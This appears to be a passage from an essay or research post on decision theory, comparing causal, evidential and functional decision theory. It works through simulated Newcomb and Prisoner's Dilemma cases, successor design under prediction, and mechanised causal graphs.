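In the main example of Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories and makes her decision twice, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. In one version, each of her decisions behaves as if it were based on three simulations of Dorothea, and it matches the majority of them five times in six. There are then six simulations in all, so Dorothea should give herself a six-sevenths chance of being one of them. Three policies are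 ratifiable for her: never cooperating (worth about 2.08 with the paper's payoffs), cooperating about 36% of the time (about 1.68) and cooperating about 88% of the time (about 2.19). Of all the policies she could follow, the 88% policy is the best and the 36% policy is the worst.

Newcomb's problem has a milder version of this difficulty if the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, as in *When to take one box, when to take two*. If each participant one-boxes with probability p, a simulated participant's choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree. The causal advantage of one-boxing is:

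¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

Neal finds that the best policy is to one-box with probability 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. He takes this to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must always choose alike. But someone convinced that all her other instances will two-box has no causal reason to one-box, since doing so would leave her $250 worse off on average. She has a causal reason to one-box once she gives each of the others more than about one chance in 6,000 of one-boxing.

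### Where the method fails

All these results need a continuous dependence function. If a predictor measures p exactly and fills the box only if it is above one half, the function jumps at that point. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with jumps, no reasonable self-locating beliefs can make the ex ante optimal policy ratifiable. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy that might exist, thinks that her act makes that copy more likely to act the same way, and gives no credence to being somewhere that her policy guarantees nobody will ever be.

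The instances must also be able to randomize independently. Cooper and colleagues show why with a variant of the case in which a seller offers two boxes at $1 each. She simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the real buyer's choice always matches the simulation's, he can never find the money and should buy nothing. But a causal buyer who suspects he is simulated will still buy if he gives any credence to being real, because whichever box the simulation is less likely to take seems worth more than its $1 price.

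A footnote in the paper raises a different problem, about the standard of success. Suppose the predictor bases his forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. A causal reasoner who imagines committing to one-box at any time after her birth sees no benefit in it, because the commitment cannot change her genes. One-boxing is therefore *ex ante* optimal in the paper's evidential sense, but not by the causal standard at any date in her life. She could imagine choosing her own genes before birth, but the causal standard gives her no reason to judge from that point. The theorems can still apply to this predictor if his forecasts vary smoothly with her policy. But to use them, she has to think that she might be a reading of her own DNA, even though a DNA test doesn't deliberate about boxes.

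*When to take one box, when to take two* also argues for taking both boxes when the predictor sorts people into categories. Neal imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and reading. A predictor is 80% accurate, perhaps using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The participants don't know which records he uses or why those records predict their choices. Neal argues that they would clearly take both boxes if they knew all the causal connections, so they should also take both when they don't. He would also recommend taking both if the predictor used a detailed but unconscious simulation, because a conscious participant knows that she isn't the simulation.

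### Three ways to predict what a parent will build

Cooper and colleagues don't discuss agents who design successors, so applying their approach to the 6am problem is not a step they take. Applied there, it gives three different answers, depending on what the predictor runs. The table assumes that a parent who might be simulated assigns a probability of one half to being simulated.

| What the 6am predictor does | Value to the parent of a one-boxing design | What a child left with CDT would do |
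|---|---|---|
| Simulates the parent and her child | +$499,500 | One-box |
| Simulates only the parent's design choice | +$499,500 | Two-box |
| Reads a record and runs neither | −$1,000 | Two-box |

If the predictor simulates both parent and child, he watches the simulated parent choose a design and then the simulated child choose between the boxes. The parent at 7am may be the simulated one, in which case choosing a one-boxing design causes the real box to be full. She doesn't have to design the child specially to one-box, because a child that reasons causally at 9am can't tell whether it is real either and will one-box for the same reason. But she has to care about the real parent's child, who gets the winnings. If she is simulated, so is her own child, and it will never spend anything.

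If the predictor simulates only the design choice, he stops once the simulated parent has produced a blueprint and works out from it what the child would do. The parent has the same reason as before to choose a one-boxing design. But her child knows that nobody has simulated it, so it must be real, and under CDT it would take both boxes. The predictor would see this in the blueprint and leave the box empty, so the parent has to bind the child to one-box. A binding device fitted after the scan was previously worth −$1,000 to her and is now worth $499,500. Son-of-CDT, the procedure she would install, then one-boxes on this old scan because its design may have caused the forecast.

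If the predictor relies on a record, such as her DNA or a note that she follows CDT, neither parent nor child has a simulated counterpart. The earlier calculation still applies, and she builds a child that two-boxes on his problem.

A parent who is unsure whether the predictor simulated her can combine these cases. If s is the probability that he did, a thirder's credence in being the simulation is s/(1 + s), so she builds a one-boxer when s is above 1 in 1,000. In retro blackmail, an agent that expects its other instance to be unpatched takes the patch only if s is above one half. The researcher can predict a causal reasoner without simulations, so he can exploit this by making it known that he never runs any. The agent will then refuse the patch and pay him.

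### Giving decision rules their own nodes

Whether the parent can affect the forecast depends on which arrows lead to it and on where in the graph she intervenes. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) uses a graph in which a single hidden state influences both the agent's act and what she observes afterwards. This graph is enough to distinguish EDT from CDT but not to model successors, because a parent's rule and a child's rule come into existence at different times.

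MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each ordinary event in the graph a second node, its *mechanism*, which fixes how the event responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the rule to the decision, and another chain runs from the rule to the prediction. Write D for the decision, R for the rule, U for the payoff and *do* for an intervention. The theories maximize:

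CDT: E(U | do(D), observations)

EDT: E(U | D, observations)

FDT: E(U | do(R)), in a graph that includes logical dependence

Setting the decision D cuts its link to the rule R, and so to the prediction. Conditioning on D keeps that link, and setting R changes both the decision and the prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues consider problems with one decision, but their method extends to a parent, a child and a 6am scan. The graph has two chains that start and finish at the same nodes:

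Parent's rule → design → child's rule → child's choice → payoff

Parent's rule → 6am prediction → payoff

Neither the design nor the child's rule causally affects the 6am prediction. The child's rule would affect an 8am prediction, so a causal parent cares how her design handles later scans.

| Parent's theory | What she sets or conditions on at 7am | Effect on the 6am prediction | Child's choice on the 6am scan |
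|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Sets the design | None | Two-boxes |
| EDT, box unseen | Conditions on the design | Changes her estimate of it | One-boxes |
| FDT | Sets her procedure's output wherever anyone models it | Changes it | One-boxes |

The FDT row assumes that the predictor modelled the parent's procedure. If an evidential parent has seen inside the box, she also conditions on its contents, which blocks the path back through her rule.

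The graph also resolves an apparent disagreement about causal reasoners who select policies. MacDermott and colleagues include an "updateless CDT", which sets the rule instead of the act and ignores observations but uses only physical causes. It one-boxes in their Newcomb problem, whereas a causal parent who selects policies at 7am builds a child that two-boxes on the 6am scan. The results differ because of when the rule is set. In their graph, a single node represents the rule throughout, and it comes before the prediction. But a physical rule can change between 6am and 7am, so the parent's graph needs a node for each time, with only the 6am node leading to the prediction. Setting her rule at 7am therefore doesn't affect the prediction. FDT doesn't have to choose between times, because the output of a procedure, considered as a piece of mathematics, has no date.

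A simulation would add a second design node, inside the predictor, with an arrow to his forecast. The causal parent wouldn't know which of the two design nodes is hers. Cooper and colleagues point out that an agent who reasons about simulations can influence her physical choice or the prediction, but not both, whereas under FDT and similar theories she influences both. This explains the factor of two in Neal's calculations.

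The theories also differ in how an agent could learn which arrows to draw. MacDermott and colleagues note that an evidential reasoner needs only to observe similar agents, while a causal reasoner could learn from a randomized trial, provided the predictor can't foresee who gets which treatment. If an experimenter assigned designs to parents at random at 7am, the designs would be unrelated to what was in the 6am boxes, and the one-boxing designs would bring in $1,000 less on average. If the experimenter instead assigned decision rules before the scan, the boxes would match the rules. Nobody knows of a trial that would reveal logical dependence, and MacDermott and colleagues consider this a problem for FDT. They suggest that conditioning on one's rule, without updating on observations, would probably do as well and require only ordinary data. This approach seems to differ from FDT only in disputed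 cases like the smoking lesion, but a predictor who relies on a genetic record may be such a case.
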